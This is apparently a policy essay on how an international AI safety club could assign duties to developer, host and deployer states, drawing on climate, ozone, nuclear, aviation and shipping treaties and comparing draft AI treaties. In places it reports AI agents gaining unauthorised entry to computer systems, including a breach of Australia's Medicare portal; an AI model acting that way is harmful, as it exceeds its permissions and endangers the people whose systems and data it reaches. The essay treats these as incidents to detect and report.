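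The lag gives other states time to prepare. If a closed model shows that it can break into a common type of server, they can fix their own servers before an open-weight model can do the same. A ministry that needs six months to replace an old system would have enough time with a one-year lag but not with a three-month lag. If the warning took 92 days to arrive, as it did in Australia, a three-month lag would be over before the ministry had started.

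### Theft of stored weights

If someone steals a closed model's weights, anyone who gets a copy can use it almost like an open-weight model. The developer decides where copies go and can encrypt them, so it should act first, under rules set by its home state. But it cannot vet the staff or secure the premises at every site where a customer runs the model, so the state where the servers are located has to require the operator to do so.

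This duty can fall on a state that hosts no frontier training. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive, and a few servers can run the model. A health ministry that keeps such a model in its own building is far below any sensible threshold for a host state, but it has a complete copy of weights that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

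Limiting outgoing data is one fairly cheap protection. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the terabyte in a little over two hours. If the servers could send only ten megabits per second, which is plenty for text answers, copying it would take about nine days, leaving time for an alarm to go off. The operator would also need to control who can touch the machines, since somebody could walk out with the drive.

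When a model's weights are not public, each extra site that holds them adds to the risk of theft. If twenty sites each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 per cent. A club should therefore apply the same security rules at every site, however poor the state, and let a state that cannot meet them use the model over the internet instead.

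### Capability gained from more computation at use

A finished model can do more if its user lets it work longer on a problem or runs many copies at once, and training thresholds don't measure this gain.

A data centre with 10,000 older chips is too small for a 90-day frontier training run but could run about 40,000 AI agents, so a club that defined host states only by training capacity might leave out the country where it is located. Producing one token takes roughly two operations for each parameter the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, one of these chips could in theory produce 2,000 tokens a second. If it manages a tenth of that in practice and each agent needs 50 tokens a second, one chip can run four agents.

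The developer of a closed model can limit how much computation each customer gets, and its home state can require it to test the model with a generous computation allowance before release. With an open-weight model, the host state is best placed to act, because the computing provider knows who has rented thousands of chips. The customer checks for training runs would also work here if they covered large jobs that use finished models. A deployer state whose residents rent chips abroad can do very little except help identify the customer.

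### A possible minimum

These risks suggest four duties for every member, including those that train nothing:

- **A contact point** that can receive a warning at any hour and knows whom to tell.
- **Incident reporting**, limited to serious incidents that the government already knows about. These would include an AI agent's unauthorised entry into a computer system, misuse that disrupts an essential service, and theft of unpublished weights. A first notice could be due within 72 hours and a fuller report within a month.
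- **Help with investigations**, such as saving records, questioning a suspect or identifying a customer.
- **Security rules** wherever somebody stores the unpublished weights of a frontier model.

The first duty would apply from the day a state joins, while the other three would require work only when an event triggers them. A small administration might face the following workload in a year. All the numbers are assumptions.

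| Task | Assumed work | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Handling warnings from other members | 50 warnings, one day each | 50 |
| Reporting incidents | 20 reports, three days each | 60 |
| Helping with investigations | 4 requests, 15 days each | 60 |
| Checking stored weights | 2 sites, two visits each, two people for three days | 24 |
| Exercises and an annual report | | 20 |

The total is 214 days, or about one full-time official. The official who answers questions about chip shipments could also do this work. Staffing a separate desk day and night would take about five more people and raise the cost from roughly $100,000 to $600,000 a year. A small state could avoid most of the extra cost by using the duty officer of its existing cybersecurity team, or by sharing a desk with its neighbours. One serious attack would still overwhelm a single official, so the club would need specialists it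 could send.

### The objection that deployers create little risk

Even one official may be hard to justify in a country that has few cybersecurity staff and has never caused an AI incident. The geomastery blog post *a harder target* makes a related point about Australian rules for small infrastructure operators, arguing that a mandate shifts the burden to those least able to bear it. The post cites a concession in a government review that reporting takes scarce staff away from improving security and responding to incidents. A ministry with two competent engineers should not have them filing reports during an attack.

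Australia's plans partly support this objection. In November 2026 the government proposed six duties for frontier companies that operate in Australia, including a duty to report incidents quickly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the duties are not aimed at the many organisations that only use AI.

The Medicare case is also weaker evidence for a deployer's duty to report than it first appears. Australia's systems had not detected the breach, so Australia would have had nothing to report before OpenAI's email and instead needed a right to be informed.

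States that only deploy AI see things that the developer does not. Suppose an agent tries the same trick in twenty countries, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing. If all twenty report what they notice, the chance that the club hears of it is about 88 per cent. If only five have to report, it falls to about 41 per cent. Developers might also hide incidents or be unaware of them, as OpenAI was for 54 days. If deploying states had no duty to report, the club would depend on companies' accounts of their own failures.

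A government may also prefer not to report an incident, since a report can reveal its poor security. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the breach but did not release the findings, according to Guardian reporting quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). There may be good security reasons for withholding them, but another country with the same kind of portal would want to know how the agent got in. A confidential report to the club could provide that information without exposing it to hackers.

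The burden seems small enough to accept if the club keeps the duty narrow. States should not have to search every hospital and bank for AI incidents, and a two-page form should be enough for the first notice.

### A duty to report and a right to be informed

States should have both a duty to report incidents and a right to receive reports, though warnings would mostly go from developer states to deployer states. A deployer state that learnt of a serious incident would tell the club. In return, it could expect the developer's home state to make the company warn it, preserve the evidence and answer its investigators' questions.

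Governments and companies will report more if they don't expect punishment for it. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's proposal that regulators should not penalise companies using information the companies were required to disclose about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A club could treat its members similarly. If it cut a state's chip supply because the state had reported a theft of model weights, the next state to suffer a theft would probably keep it secret.

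The right to be informed is harder to secure as long as the United States stays outside the club. Members would have to require companies such as OpenAI to inform them directly, as a condition of selling to their citizens. Australia plans to do this, though it has not yet defined an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. Australia may be a large enough market to insist on this condition. A country of a million people probably is not, but it could benefit if all members imposed the condition together.

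The companies would not need to deal with every government separately. The Australian committee suggests that developers training abroad could meet its requirements through the existing network of AI safety institutes. A club's secretariat could likewise accept one incident notice and pass it to each affected state.

Warnings should also go to non-members. A flaw in a non-member's hospital network endangers patients who had no say in whether their state joined, and attackers could use that network to reach hospitals in member states.

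## How lighter duties have worked in climate, nuclear, aviation and shipping treaties

A deployer state could meet these duties with about one official. The harder problem is that it may later build a large data centre or attract a frontier developer while keeping terms written for a state with neither. Governments have faced this problem before in treaties that require less of some states than of others, and several of those treaties have decades of results.

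| Regime | Who has lighter duties | What ends them |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol (greenhouse gases) | Every state that is not on a fixed list | An amendment to the list |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Developing countries that use little of the controlled chemicals | A date in the treaty |
| Nuclear safeguards | States with very little nuclear material | More material, or a decision to build a nuclear facility |
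| CORSIA (carbon offsets for airlines) | Flights to and from small and poor states | The state's decision to join |
| Shipping conventions | Nobody, once a ship enters a member's port | Not applicable |

### Kyoto's fixed list

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, capped the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 countries and the European Community for 2008 to 2012. Together the caps came to about 5 per cent below the 1990 level. China, India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the other developing countries had to report on their emissions but had no cap.

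All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol until the end of 2012 complied, although nine emitted more than their allowance and used credits to cover the excess. Russia and its neighbours complied mainly because the collapse of Soviet industry had cut their emissions before the protocol was signed. The United States never ratified it. In July 1997 its Senate had voted 95–0 against any agreement that limited American emissions without also setting commitments for developing countries in the same period. Canada ratified the protocol but later withdrew.

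Meanwhile the world's emissions grew by about half. The listed countries' share of carbon dioxide from burning fuel, counting the United States, fell from roughly two-thirds in 1990 to roughly two-fifths in 2012. China's share rose from about 11 per cent to 28 per cent, and it overtook the United States in about 2006, but it stayed off the list. By 2012, a further 5 per cent cut in all the listed countries would have lowered the world's emissions by only 2 per cent.

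Some of this growth was displaced from listed countries. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated that Kyoto commitments raised the carbon contained in a listed country's imports from unlisted countries by about 8 per cent. That is far too little to explain China's rise, which would have happened under almost any treaty.

Belarus had trouble getting on the list even though it asked for a ceiling. The parties adopted an amendment in 2006 to give it one, but too few of them ratified the amendment for it to take effect. The parties also adopted an amendment setting new ceilings for 2013 to 2020, but it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

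An AI club with a fixed list would have the same trouble much sooner. Between 1990 and 2012, the ratio of listed to unlisted emissions fell from 2:1 to 2:3, a factor of three. If unlisted activity outgrows listed activity by a factor r each year, a shift of that size takes

t = ln 3 / ln r

years. In Kyoto's case r was about 1.05, so the shift took 22 years. If computing capacity outside the listed states doubled each year relative to capacity inside them, it would take 19 months. Doubling is only an assumption, but the Abu Dhabi campus alone could take a state from no AI chips in the public cloud to frontier scale in about three years. An amendment procedure like Kyoto's could not keep up with that.

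The comparison with the Kyoto Protocol is weaker on why the United States refused to join. The Senate objected because China, a large competitor, would have had no emissions limit. An AI safety club that assigned duties by role would give China a developer's duties, which would remove that objection, though American politicians could raise others.

### Montreal's grace period

The 1987 Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay each round of cuts by ten years, but only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. The United States was then using more than a kilogram per person. Members later tightened the timetable, requiring rich countries to stop using CFCs by 1996 and Article 5 countries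 by 2010, with a few exceptions for essential uses.

Article 5 countries have also received money from a Multilateral Fund, which richer members have paid into since 1991. The fund covers the extra cost of switching to other chemicals, such as new factory equipment and training for repair technicians, and has approved more than $4 billion. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out of the treaty unless those countries showed that they were meeting the same limits as members.

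China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after richer countries had agreed to create the fund. Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it once used. It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the money, the trade limits or the affordable substitutes that chemical companies found.

The delay did limited harm. In the mid-1990s, Article 5 countries used roughly 160,000 tons of CFCs a year, about 15 per cent of what the whole world had used in 1986. The two timetables also encouraged smuggling, because factories in Russia and in developing countries were still making chemicals that American buyers could get at home only at a heavily taxed price, if at all. An estimated 10,000 to 20,000 tons entered the United States illegally each year during the same period. A club that let one group of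 members trade chips freely and restricted another would encourage chip smuggling in the same way.

The trade limits are the part of the Montreal Protocol that best suits AI, because few companies make advanced chips, just as few made CFCs. The protocol's exemption from those limits for non-members that comply with its rules would also be useful to a club. A government that dislikes the club's politics could keep its chip supply by accepting the same inspections as members.

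The ozone treaty's grace period is a poor fit for frontier AI. Ozone loss builds up ton by ton, so members could estimate the harm from a delay in advance and decide to accept it. With frontier AI, a single training run might do the harm, and a host with a ten-year grace period on inspections could complete forty consecutive 90-day runs in one data centre before it had to inspect anything. Grace periods make more sense for duties that can be delayed with limited damage, such as publishing an annual report.

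A limit per person, like Montreal's, would also be a mistake. At 0.3 kilograms each, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tons a year, slightly more than the United States used in 1986. The flaw did not matter much because China never came close, using less than 60,000 tons in the mid-1990s. If an AI club allowed lighter duties up to one advanced chip for every 10,000 people, India could install 140,000 chips, enough for four frontier runs at once, while Singapore would lose its lighter duties at about 600 chips. A frontier run is no safer in a country with more people, so the threshold has to be a total for the whole state.

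Atmospheric measurements also helped check compliance with the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production. They later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again within a couple of years. Air samples can't reveal an undeclared AI training run, so a club has to get more of its information from declarations and visits.

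### The Small Quantities Protocol

Nuclear safeguards come closer to sorting states by role. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, and let inspectors check it. Many of these states have almost nothing to declare. In 1974 the IAEA standardised a Small Quantities Protocol for them, which is added to a state's safeguards agreement and suspends most of the detailed procedures.

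To qualify for the lighter terms, a state could have no more than one kilogram of plutonium. The limits were higher for less sensitive material, such as ten tons for natural uranium. The state also could not have any such material in a nuclear facility. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a first bomb needs about eight kilograms of plutonium, so a state stopped qualifying well before it had enough for a bomb.

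The weakness was that nobody outside could check whether a state qualified. The old text of the Small Quantities Protocol did not require an opening report, and as the IAEA (2005) explained, a state could hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them. Inspectors had no right to make ordinary visits. A state that built a reactor had to give only six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards* (2005). A separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Only 20 of the 75 states that then had a Small Quantities Protocol had brought an Additional Protocol into force, and even those 20 did not have to provide an opening report.

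The agency had no credible information that any of these states was working on nuclear weapons. That was only mildly reassuring, because an agency seldom finds much evidence in a country it cannot visit.

In 2005 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, offered its governing board two ways to fix the small quantities protocol. He preferred to stop granting it and ask existing holders to give it up, which would have brought regular accounts and routine inspections everywhere. The board chose his other option, which was to keep the protocol but make it stricter. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the changes, which have close equivalents for an AI club.

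| | Old text | Text of 2005 | Equivalent in an AI club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A state with little material and none in a facility | A state with little material and no existing or planned facility | A state with few AI chips and no large data centre built or planned |
| Opening report | None | All nuclear material | All large holdings of AI chips |
| Notice of a new facility | Six months before material arrives | As soon as the state decides to build or authorise it | When the state grants the building permit |
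| Inspections | Suspended | Permitted | Permitted |

Duties under the new text are still light. A state can combine its routine reports into one a year, and most of the detailed procedures remain suspended. Full duties return automatically, without a vote by the other members, when the state passes the quantity limit or decides to build a facility.

States have been slow to adopt the new text. The board could insist on it for new protocols, but each state with the old text had to agree to the change through an exchange of letters. The old text was in force in 76 states in September 2005. By 30 June 2025, 86 states had the new text and 13 still had the old one, according to IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In June 2026 the European Union (*EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026) and the Australian Permanent Mission to the United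 Nations, Vienna (*Agenda item 5(c)*, 2026) were still urging the remaining states to switch.

Each year the agency states whether a country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. Its main sanction is to withhold that conclusion, as it now does for states still on the old text. This embarrasses a government but has little other effect. An AI club could impose a stronger sanction by making chip deliveries depend on an up-to-date conclusion.

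### Saudi Arabia's change of status

Saudi Arabia signed the old form of the protocol in June 2005, three days after the start of the meeting at which the board discussed its faults. The Saudi foreign ministry said the country had no reactors, nuclear facilities or fissionable material. The protocol took effect in 2009 and was still in force when Saudi Arabia began building a small research reactor around 2018.

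Under the new text, Saudi Arabia would have lost its light terms when it decided to build that reactor, but the old text let it keep them until shortly before fuel arrived. In 2023 the government announced that it would switch to full safeguards, which the agency had demanded for years (The Algemeiner, *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*). It made the formal request in July 2024 (VOA, 2024), and IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* records that the protocol ended on 31 December 2024. Saudi Arabia had kept its light terms for about six years after construction began.

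Ahmad (2024), in *Small Quantities Protocol to Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement*, lists the preparation that full safeguards then required: a regulator, a national system for accounting for nuclear material, a first inventory, arrangements for inspections, trained staff, and controls on imports and exports. A country that plans a reactor for a decade can do this work over the same period, but one whose first large data centre opens 18 months after the permit would have to begin at once and borrow staff.

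Saudi Arabia also shows how a supplier can undercut a common standard. In July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation deal that allows the kingdom to enrich uranium and, unlike an earlier American plan, does not require the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia instead (Khaleej Times, *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, called the deal's inspection terms "very satisfactory" (Murphy, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, 2026). American lawmakers had yet to approve the deal in mid-November. A host state that both American and Chinese chip suppliers wanted as a customer could bargain in the same way, unless the suppliers first agreed on their minimum terms.

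### How close the nuclear precedent is

For a state that trains nothing, the revised Small Quantities Protocol is the best model of the five. Eligibility depends on a state's nuclear material and facilities, not its income, so a poor state with a reactor cannot have it. The protocol covers about half of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, much as a deployer's terms would probably cover most members of a club. It also counts material that a state has "within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere". Similar wording in a club's rules would stop a state from keeping a deployer's terms while one of its companies directed frontier training abroad.

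The protocol is a worse fit for a state that uses AI heavily. A country with a gram of plutonium in a laboratory has very little nuclear activity of any kind, while a deployer state may run its hospitals, banks and ministries on frontier models. The protocol is a precedent for a deployer's duties on training, but the club would need other precedents for duties on misuse, stolen weights and incident warnings.

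The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays much the same from year to year. A club could copy the IAEA's margin and end light terms at one-eighth of the chips a frontier run needs, or 4,000 of the older chips used in the earlier examples. But if better training methods halve that need each year, as assumed earlier, the margin would be gone in three years.

Another difference is that nuclear inspectors mainly look for what a government might be doing in secret, whereas a club's inspectors would mainly check companies, some of them foreign. This could make a club's inspections easier for governments to accept. A Malaysian official, for example, can let inspectors into a foreign tenant's data centre without implying that Malaysia itself is under suspicion.

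The nuclear regime is no model for setting the duties of the states with the most advanced AI. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers offer selected facilities for inspection voluntarily, so some of the states with the most dangerous material have some of the lightest inspection duties. An AI safety club built the same way would inspect Norway but let the United States decide which facilities in California to open to inspectors.

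The IAEA also varies its inspections among states with full safeguards. Its analysts estimate how long a state would need to obtain material for a weapon by each technically possible path. They call a path near-term if it would take up to two years, medium-term if it would take two to five, and long-term if it would take more than five. The IAEA inspects more where paths are shorter or materials are more sensitive. It says this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination", because it applies the same method to each state and only the results differ.

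A club could similarly calculate each state's paths to a frontier training run. A state whose data centre already has 40,000 chips needs only a tenant, so its path takes weeks. A state that has the building and the power but no chips might need six months, and a state with neither perhaps two years. Inspectors could visit the first state monthly, the second quarterly and the third hardly ever. This need not take more inspectors. When the IAEA refined its method for 45 states, the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

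### Aircraft and ships

Unlike a reactor, an aircraft can take off from one state, land in another and belong to an airline from a third. Kyoto's negotiators could not agree which state should count the emissions from international flights and shipping. In 1996 the climate convention's technical advisers had considered eight options, including assigning them to the country that sold the fuel, by the nationality of the airline or shipping company, or by the place of departure or arrival. The protocol left these emissions out of national ceilings, and the listed countries were to deal with them through the UN's aviation and shipping agencies.

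In 2016 the aviation agency, ICAO, adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), under which airlines buy credits from projects that are supposed to cut emissions elsewhere. About 130 states had volunteered to take part by 2026, but China, India and Russia had not. The scheme becomes compulsory in 2027, with exemptions for the least developed countries, small island states, landlocked developing countries and states with very little international air traffic.

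The exemptions apply to routes, not airlines. A flight counts only if the states at both ends take part, and then every airline on the route owes credits under the same formula, wherever it comes from:

credits = E × (T − B) / T

The amount an airline must offset depends on its own emissions on covered routes, the total from all airlines on those routes, and a baseline, now 85 per cent of the 2019 level. If total emissions match the 2019 level, each airline has to offset 15 per cent of its own. An airline from an exempt country must offset emissions on a route between two participating states, while a German airline has nothing to offset on a route to an exempt country. If ICAO had exempted airlines by nationality, those from exempt states could have undercut their competitors on the same route, and other airlines would have had a reason to move their registered offices to exempt states.

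In aviation, states that are exempt from carbon offsetting still have to collect emissions figures. Any airline above a modest size must report its international emissions to its home state, whether or not that state takes part in offsetting. An AI club could similarly require everyone to report training runs and impose further duties only where the conditions for them apply.

CORSIA has produced few results so far, so it is better evidence of what governments will agree to than of what works. No airline had to offset anything for 2021 to 2023, because the pandemic kept emissions below the baseline. Critics also doubt that many of the credits represent real cuts in emissions.

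Its rule about both ends is a weakness that a club should avoid. If states with 80 per cent of air traffic took part, and traffic were spread evenly over all possible pairs, the scheme would cover only

0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent

of it. An offshore training run also has two ends, the developer's home state and the host. If a club's rules applied when either state was a member, the same participation would give

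1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96 per cent

The true figures would differ because developers and hosts are not paired at random, but a rule that applies when either the developer's or the host's state participates always covers at least as much as a rule that requires both.

If a rule covers flights with only one end in a participating state, the state at the other end may object, and even a market as large as the European Union could not easily impose such a rule on foreign airlines by itself. In 2012 the EU began to charge for emissions on all flights into or out of its airports, whatever the airline's nationality. China and India told their airlines not to comply, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to take part. Within a year the EU had limited the charge to flights inside Europe.

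Shipping has managed it better, perhaps because port inspections began with safety and oil spills rather than a charge. A shipowner can register a vessel in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands without going there, and those three registers together hold more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage. If a ship's duties depended only on its flag, owners could register in the state that imposed the fewest.

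Governments closed this gap in conventions such as MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. Members must apply its rules to ships from non-member states as far as needed to ensure "no more favourable treatment". A port official can board a foreign ship, check its certificates and equipment, and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. The flag state does not have to consent, because the ship entered the port voluntarily.

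European ports and Canada coordinate these inspections under an agreement, the Paris Memorandum. Their inspectors detained nearly one in ten of the ships they inspected in 2000, and about one in 25 in recent years. Newer ships and changes in how inspectors choose which ships to inspect may explain part of the fall. The system misses ships that avoid strict ports. Hundreds of old tankers now carry sanctioned oil under doubtful flags between countries with lax checks.

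In 2011 the IMO, the shipping agency, considered energy-efficiency standards for new ships. Some developing countries wanted the standards to reflect the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which conflicted with the shipping principle of equal treatment. Members voted 49 to 5 to apply the standards to ships of every flag, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the five. As a concession, flag states could postpone the standards for up to four years, and members promised technical help. A permanent exemption for developing countries' flags would have been nearly useless, since most owners could have re-registered their ships to get it.

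Airlines and shipowners can change where they are registered much more cheaply than they can change their routes, so the aviation and shipping regimes attach the main duty to the flight or the port call. Applying the same tests to every AI training run that involves a club member would remove most of what a developer could save by moving its run abroad.

For AI, the closest equivalent to a port is a member's market, cloud or chip supply. Whatever its nationality or its home state's income, a developer from outside the club would need the same safety case as a member's developer before it could sell its model in a member's market or train on chips that a member supplied. But the rule would do little about a developer that needs nothing from members, just as port inspections do little about a tanker that never visits the port.

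Ships are also easier to inspect than models. An official can check a ship's engine and oil records, but an evaluator can't see everything that went into a finished model. A port can also hold a ship, while a regulator that blocks a model's sale can't hold the copies already abroad. Equal treatment at the market therefore has to supplement the host's inspection of the training run, not replace it.

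### Terms an AI club could borrow

These five regimes are useful sources of design ideas and of examples of faults, but they are not proof that a design will work. They differ from one another in many ways at once, so nobody can separate the effect of Montreal's fund from that of its cheap substitutes, or the effect of Kyoto's list from that of China's growth. The sample also has survivorship bias, since all five came into force and lasted, while talks that broke down over unequal duties leave no record of this kind. Other treaties could support different conclusions. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, has no lighter tier for poor states and requires every member to declare chemical plants above the same thresholds.

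Still, some of the faults have clear causes. Kyoto's list became outdated because most of the parties had to ratify any change. The old nuclear text remained in use because each state could keep it for as long as it liked. A club can avoid both faults with a threshold that applies automatically. The threshold for lighter duties should be well below what a frontier training run needs.

Saudi Arabia's six years are a good argument for requiring early notice, at the building permit stage. The lighter terms should end then too, because otherwise the state has no reason to prepare until the chips arrive. An opening declaration of existing chips is just as important, because without one members have to take each state's word that it is below the threshold.

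The Montreal Protocol offers a good model for periodic review. Its members assess the science at least every four years. They can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, provided that majority includes most of the Article 5 countries voting and most of the others voting. The new limit binds all members after about six months, without fresh ratification. A club could lower its compute threshold in the same way, with separate majorities among developer states and the rest, so that neither group could impose a threshold on the other. It would have to hold reviews at least once a year, and six months' notice may be too long.

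**Equal treatment of mobile operators** should apply to developers, cloud companies and chip dealers from any state, member or not.

Lighter duties should expire every two years unless the state renews them by declaring its chips and planned data centres again. If it doesn't, full duties would apply until it does. Under such a rule, the 13 states still on the old nuclear text in 2025 would have had to accept the new one by about 2007.

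## What proposed AI agreements ask of each kind of state, and what they offer in return

Before accepting terms like these, a government would want to know what it gets in return and who can change the terms later. Researchers, not governments, have drafted several agreements detailed enough to answer both questions. None of the drafts sorts states into developers, hosts and deployers, so this section infers the duties of each from the clauses.

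### Five drafts

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or models. A state would pass if it had put the international rules into law and could enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and could stop selling chips there. The idea comes partly from aviation. ICAO audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and American regulators can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if they conclude that the country falls short of ICAO's standards.

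In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield models his proposals on nuclear treaties. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check whether states met them. Members of his Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met the safeguards.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with a compute threshold. Auditors would examine models above the threshold, along with their developers' information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. In early 2025, the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had such institutes or similar bodies. A deployer state without one would have to rely on other countries' judgement or set up its own.

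The last two drafts would halt frontier development. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI has similar articles. Both would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require governments to report runs above 10^22, but they would put different states in charge.

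The table compares four of the drafts.

| | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Annotated draft | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer state | Licenses models above 10^24 operations and the firms that train them | Regulates frontier runs to the agency's standards | Bans runs above 10^24 and reports those above 10^22 to a new agency | Same ban, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve runs above 10^22 |
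| Host state | Licenses data centres with more than about 1,000 chips | Tracks its chips, and may later admit auditors | Moves every cluster above 16 H100s to a declared, monitored site | Same |
| Deployer state | Same laws, if it wants a certificate | Little, unless it wants many advanced chips | Controls on AI research, protection for whistleblowers | Controls on AI research, with an agency to enforce them |
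| Benefits | Market access, chips, monitoring on request; amount of technology sharing not specified | Advanced chips, help with skills and computing; amounts not specified | Chip purchases normally approved; no right to other members' models | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses |
| Votes | Board seats for leading AI states and for others; shares not specified | Not specified for the agency | One per state in the full conference; a council of 15 | The US and China, each with a veto; they may admit others |
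| Non-members | Import bans, perhaps no chips | No large purchases of advanced chips | No AI chips; sanctions, and force as a last resort | Same |

### The same duties for everyone, at low thresholds

All four drafts in the table set the same duties for every member, and the work involved depends on a state's activities. None names a group of states that would get lighter terms. Two texts from autumn 2026 come closer to dividing duties by role. The Paris declaration would make everyone responsible according to their role, and the World Internet Conference paper would vary duties by capacity and level of development, but neither lists separate duties for different kinds of state.

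A state's burden under these drafts depends mostly on the thresholds, which are far below the 10^26 operations and 32,000 chips in the earlier examples. If a Kenyan university bought 24 H100s, the annotated draft would require Kenya to declare the site within 120 days, update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. The university could not throw away a broken chip until the new agency had certified its destruction. If twenty laboratories in a country had such clusters, and each quarterly update took half a day, the updates would take only 40 days of work a year. But the agency would also have to verify continuously what all twenty laboratories were computing.

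Scher and colleagues go further on training. For a run of 10^22 operations, one American and one Chinese inspector would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A run of that size takes one to three weeks on 16 H100s, depending on how efficiently the laboratory uses them. The annotated draft is more lenient because a run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

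These thresholds make sense for drafts that aim to stop anyone from approaching superintelligence. But with a threshold of 16 chips, hardly any states would count as pure deployers, so it would matter little whether deployers got lighter terms.

Trager and colleagues' proposal falls in between, but its two thresholds leave a gap. A data centre with 900 of the older chips would need no licence but could perform 10^24 operations in about 32 days. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but the data centre's operator would not be required to check whether the developer had one.

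The annotated draft also has no duty to report break-ins by AI agents or misuse of existing models, because nearly all its articles concern chips, training and research. A deployer state that joined after an incident like Australia's would have no right to a prompt warning about the next one. To fill this gap, the draft would need something like the four minimum duties described earlier.

### How the drafts treat a state that only uses AI

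Trade rules could affect a deployer state more than any safety duty. Trager and colleagues describe their import rule in two ways, which would have very different effects on a country that builds products on foreign models.

Under one version of the import rule, certified states admit AI products only if every jurisdiction in their supply chains is certified. A Kenyan company that uses an American model in its accounting software would lose its European customers if Kenya had no certificate, even though the company had trained no models. Under the other version, the AI used to develop a product must have been trained in a certified jurisdiction, so the company could keep selling in Europe as long as the United States was certified. The first version puts strong pressure on Kenya to join. The second suits a safety club better because it puts the pressure on states where companies train models.

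Both versions would be hard to enforce. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. They suggest that a state might have to write the import ban into its own law to earn its certificate. This would make enforcement the default, because stopping the punishment of an outsider would take political effort. But it would also give a small deployer state a new duty, and its customs officers could not tell by inspecting a shipment of car parts which AI model had helped design them.

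Otherwise, a certificate could cost such a state very little. The organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked, and the government would keep the power to punish them. States have received this kind of help in aviation. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and France, the UK and Singapore provided courses. It is unclear whether a country with no data centres would have to prove that it could regulate one. If it did, it would be paying for a regulator it didn't use, which was worth almost nothing in the earlier calculation.

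The annotated draft is much harsher on outsiders. Members could not sell them AI chips except in unusual cases, and would need the agency's permission to sell them any other "advanced" chip. The draft defines "advanced" as 28-nanometre technology or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary laptops and phones. A government with no interest in training AI might therefore join just to keep buying office computers. The rule would probably increase membership, but schools and hospitals would suffer if their government stayed out, even though a school's laptops don't make a frontier training run possible.

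### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Three of the drafts borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the best-known case of states accepting unequal limits in return for benefits. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV confirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and calls for the other parties to share it. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

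States without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their commitment under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. The treaty's members agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it. Most members also benefit directly from their neighbours' restraint, whatever they think of the larger powers.

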